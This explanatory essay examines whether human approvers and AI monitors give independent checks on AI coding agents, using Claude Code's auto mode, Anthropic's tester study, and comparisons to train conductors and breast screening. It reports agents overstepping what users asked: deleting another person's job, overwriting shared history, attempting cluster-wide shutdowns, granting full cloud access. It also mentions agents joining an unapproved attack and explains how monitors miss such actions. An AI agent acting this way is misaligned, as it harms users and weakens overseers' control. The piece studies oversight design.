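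Two copies of a model are more alike than any two engineers because they have identical weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's behaviour). Even engineers who trained together differ in their eyesight, memories and how well they slept. An input that reliably misleads one copy of a model will mislead every other copy in use. Tieman and Markou point to an attack on Hugging Face in 2026, in which hundreds of agents took part without any operator's approval and few refused. The agents were also coordinating, so the attack doesn't show how many would have gone wrong separately.

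Even copies of the same model don't always give the same answer, because models generate text partly at random. In Song's experiment, on average, only about half of everything found by two separate Claude reviews was found by both. A second review can therefore catch something the first missed by chance in an open-ended search, but it helps much less with a flaw that appears every time, as the 99% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows.

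Developers also have an advantage over railroads because they can measure the conditional miss rate directly. They can show an agent's known mistakes to several possible monitors and count what each one misses. The test needs to use the agent's own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found that models reviewing their own work looked more reliable on examples written by others than on actions they had just taken, so a test using others' examples could make a poor monitor look safe.

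## Whether a human reviewer of AI agents would be an independent check

A human reviewer doesn't share an AI agent's weights or training data, so the reviewer should miss different things than the agent does. But an independent reviewer can still catch very little. In a test by Anthropic, people approving a coding agent's commands stopped only about one in seven of the dangerous ones.

### Before, during or after

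A person can approve each of an agent's actions before it happens, review the finished work, or watch and stop the agent partway through.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March, in which an AI monitor allows some actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic planned to extend it to most of its Claude apps in late October.

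In auto mode, control returns to the user after the monitor has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But a user who steps in only at that point sees the actions the monitor blocked and has no chance to catch those it wrongly allowed. A conductor who came into the cab only after PTC had applied the brakes would be in a similar position.

Reviewing finished work suits mistakes that people can undo. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check by the monitor, because version-control software keeps a history that people can review later. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents work overnight and engineers review the code changes in the morning. Like the independent verifiers in Watson and Sides's review, these engineers check the work after it is done, so they can't stop an agent from posting a password on a public website.

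Reviewers also have more to read when agents work faster. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. If total review time stays the same, reviewers have a fifth less time for each change.

One person may supervise several running agents. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, though he goes back to reviewing by hand when the work affects other teams. He can stop any session, but to do so in time he has to be looking at it.

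### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. The figure in Anthropic's earlier article was 93%. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the high rate suggests many people approve them without reading.

A human reviewer's approval rate alone can't show whether the reviewer is an independent check on an AI agent. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who refuses every dangerous command, and also refuses 2.9% of the safe ones because they want the job done differently, approves about 97% overall. A reviewer who approves every dangerous command and refuses 3% of the safe ones also approves about 97%, because dangerous commands are too rare to affect the total much. Similarly, a conductor who agrees with the engineer at 999 signals out of 1,000 may be checking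 each one carefully or barely paying attention.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing commands they wanted.

Users behave differently when Claude presents a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. This suggests that people think about what they approve when they understand the question and have a view on it. But someone can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't mean that users should have refused the same share of commands.

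Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. If a person doesn't see an action before it runs, they can't catch any errors at that stage, however careful they are.

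### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic then ran its AI monitor on the same commands.

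Anthropic reported the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other two counts follow by subtraction.

| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the monitor missed 11%. The testers missed 110 (95%) of the 116 commands that the monitor missed. If their misses had been independent of the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six. The gap suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch, although one or two commands could account for it if many testers saw the same few.

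The low correlation between the two sets of misses, about 0.09, is weak evidence that they are independent, because it could not have been much higher. Even if the testers had missed all 116 commands that the monitor missed, the correlation would have been about 0.14, because most of the testers' misses were on commands the monitor caught. When one checker is much worse than the other, the conditional miss rate is a better guide than the correlation to how much the second checker adds.

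Adding human approval to the AI monitor's check would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110. That small gain assumes people would check as carefully after the monitor had already passed a command, and laboratory work on automation bias gives good reason to doubt that they would. Adding the monitor to the human check would have helped far more, reducing misses from 910 to 110.

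The testers also refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. This is stronger evidence of habit than the 97% approval rate, because the researchers knew that all of these commands deserved refusal. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start, which could explain some of the decline.

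The results probably don't apply directly to people working on their own projects. The testers had nothing to lose if the agent deleted somebody's files, and they may not have known what the environment was supposed to contain. A programmer with years of work at stake might read more carefully, or might have approved so many harmless commands that reading them seems pointless. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing all commands. The company published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

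Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and they may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. Comparisons of accident rates for one-person and two-person trains have the same weakness.

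### What the user knows that the monitor doesn't

Anyone who read the planted commands properly could see that they were dangerous, but whether an agent's action is a mistake often depends on what the user meant. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command would have been harmful only if the job belonged to somebody else.

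Anthropic tested an earlier version of its monitor on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The monitor missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

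Anthropic found some of those 52 actions because employees had refused them. So people do catch errors of this kind, but the collection can't show how often, because it includes some actions only because someone refused them. Anthropic also warned that switching to auto mode could be a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

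A user's knowledge of their own intentions is separate data, like the conductor's axle count. Zheng and colleagues found that giving a second check separate data helped more than giving it a different model, and a human reviewer who set the task differs from the agent in both ways. But a prompt that shows only a line of code makes it hard for the reviewer to use this knowledge. A question such as "Delete these 14 branches from the copy your colleagues use?" would probably get a better answer, as long as the software determined the number and location without relying on the agent's description.

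The agent's explanation can also weaken the human check. Anthropic shows its monitor only the user's requests and the agent's actions, so that the agent can't use its messages to persuade the monitor that an action is safe. The monitor did worse in tests when Anthropic added those messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. Human reviewers usually see the explanation beside the command. Hospitals have the same problem with "primed" double checks, and reviewers could reduce it by reading the command before the explanation.

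### A brake outside the model

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which includes rules about stopping an agent mid-task. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, a model must not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, and any other AI system it delegates work to must also honour shutdown instructions. The draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

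In October, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, went further in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to pause the model or shut it down mid-task, and compared this to an emergency brake. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, lists this as one of seven principles. Another is that no model should check its own work.

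A code of conduct works only if training makes the model follow it, so whatever causes a model to go wrong might also cause it to ignore the rule about shutdown. Nadella instead wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, where it can't alter them. This makes them more independent of the agent, much as a train's emergency brake valve works whether or not the engineer agrees to stop.

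Nadella supports having models test one another, but warns that one opaque model watching another can leave a company with "nested black boxes". His remedy is a tamper-proof, human-readable record of every meaningful action. Such a record would help a human reviewer just as an outside view helps a conductor, because the reviewer would not have to rely on the agent's account of what it had done.

The conductors at Clarkston and Goodwell both had a brake, but a brake only helps if someone notices that it is time to use it. An agent can also do damage faster than a person can react. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, and the AI monitor blocked the command before it ran. A person watching the screen might have seen the command only as it took effect. Stopping an agent by hand is more useful against errors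 that build up over minutes or hours, such as working towards the wrong goal.

Stopping an agent can cause damage if it leaves a database half changed. A reviewer who is unsure can pause the agent and look more closely before deciding, whereas a conductor has no equivalent of a pause.

### A law that requires two people

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a database of faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as those that unlock a phone for its owner.

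The exception could be large because police, migration, border and asylum authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, and EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for them where the lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems of this type.

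"Separately" most naturally means that each person must make their own comparison, so simply agreeing with a colleague would not be enough. But the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. The Act's introductory text allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests that an automatic log of both verifications could be sufficient. That log would look the same whether the second person had compared the faces or just agreed with a colleague.

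Even two people who never spoke would start from the same suggested match and the same camera image. The software searches for the most similar face in the database, so when it picks the wrong person, it tends to pick someone who looks like the right one. Its errors are therefore likely to be hard cases for both reviewers, and Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts shared misses under that condition. A second person who checked different evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time, would be more independent than one who looked at the same two faces, but the law doesn't require the second person to check different evidence.

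### Breast screening with fewer readings

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. These radiologists could see the score and the system's marks on suspicious areas.

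In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and the number of cancers found at screening. In *The Lancet* in 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| | Usual double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
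| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The AI-supported procedure needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers at screening, with about the same rate of false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so interval cancers are an important second test, and there were 12% fewer of them per woman with AI support. That difference could easily be chance, but the researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was appreciably worse than double reading, and it was not.

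MASAI is good evidence that a well-chosen combination of unlike checkers can replace two similar ones without losing safety. It also has something that railroads lack, because interval cancers reveal many of the cases that everybody missed. (Some of these cancers grew after the screening, so not every one was a mistake.)

But the trial can't show how often the AI and a radiologist would miss the same cancer. The radiologists saw the AI's score, so their readings weren't independent of it. The AI also decided which mammograms got a second reader and showed every reader where to look. The AI-supported group missed about 20% of cancers. Two independent checkers who each missed 44% would together miss about that many if either could raise the alarm. So would two checkers who each missed 25%, if 78% of the cancers one missed were also missed by the other. To tell these cases apart, researchers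 would need the AI and the radiologists to assess the same mammograms without seeing each other's answers.

In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the AI decided only which ones needed a second radiologist. In Claude Code's auto mode, the AI monitor can allow an action without any person looking at it. MASAI therefore supports using AI to direct human attention, but it didn't test letting AI decide whether a person looks at all.

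### The reviewer and the conductor

A person who reviews an agent has some advantages over a conductor and lacks others.

| | Conductor | Person approving each action | Person reviewing finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | The track, the signals and the train's movement | The proposed action, often with the agent's explanation | The result, and any tests or records |
| Time available | Often a minute or two | No fixed limit, but there may be hundreds of prompts a day | Hours or days, if the damage can wait |
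| Skill needed | The rules and the route, and ideally driving | Predicting what a command will do | Finding faults in work they didn't do |
| Power to stop | A warning or the emergency brake | Refusal | Rejection, or undoing the work |

The conductor can look out of the window without asking the engineer what is there. A reviewer can open the files or query the database, but that takes effort, and the agent's summary is already on the screen. A reviewer who relies on a wrong summary will make the same mistake as the agent, even though they have nothing else in common.

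An agent that needs approval will wait for it, so the limit is the reviewer's own time. A reviewer who gets 200 prompts a day and spends 30 seconds on each will read for an hour and 40 minutes and conclude that nearly all of them are fine. At five seconds each, the job takes about 17 minutes, but five seconds may not be long enough to work out what an unfamiliar command does.

Reviewers can also lack the skill to recognise an error. In another incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the company's cloud account. A reviewer who didn't know what that role allowed would have seen nothing wrong, just as a conductor who has never driven a train may miss late braking. An expert reviewer solves this problem only if they read the prompts.

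Refusing an agent's action should be easier than challenging an engineer, because the agent has no seniority and the refusal takes effect without its consent. The testers who approved dangerous commands had no senior colleague to offend, so it is more likely that they were inattentive or didn't understand the commands.

Employers can try to reduce inattention by doing what Anthropic did in its study. They could mix harmless test commands with the real prompts, count how many each reviewer approves and tell the reviewers their results. Expecting such feedback reduced loafing in Cymek's experiments. Employers would also learn each reviewer's miss rate, though only for the kinds of mistake included in the tests.
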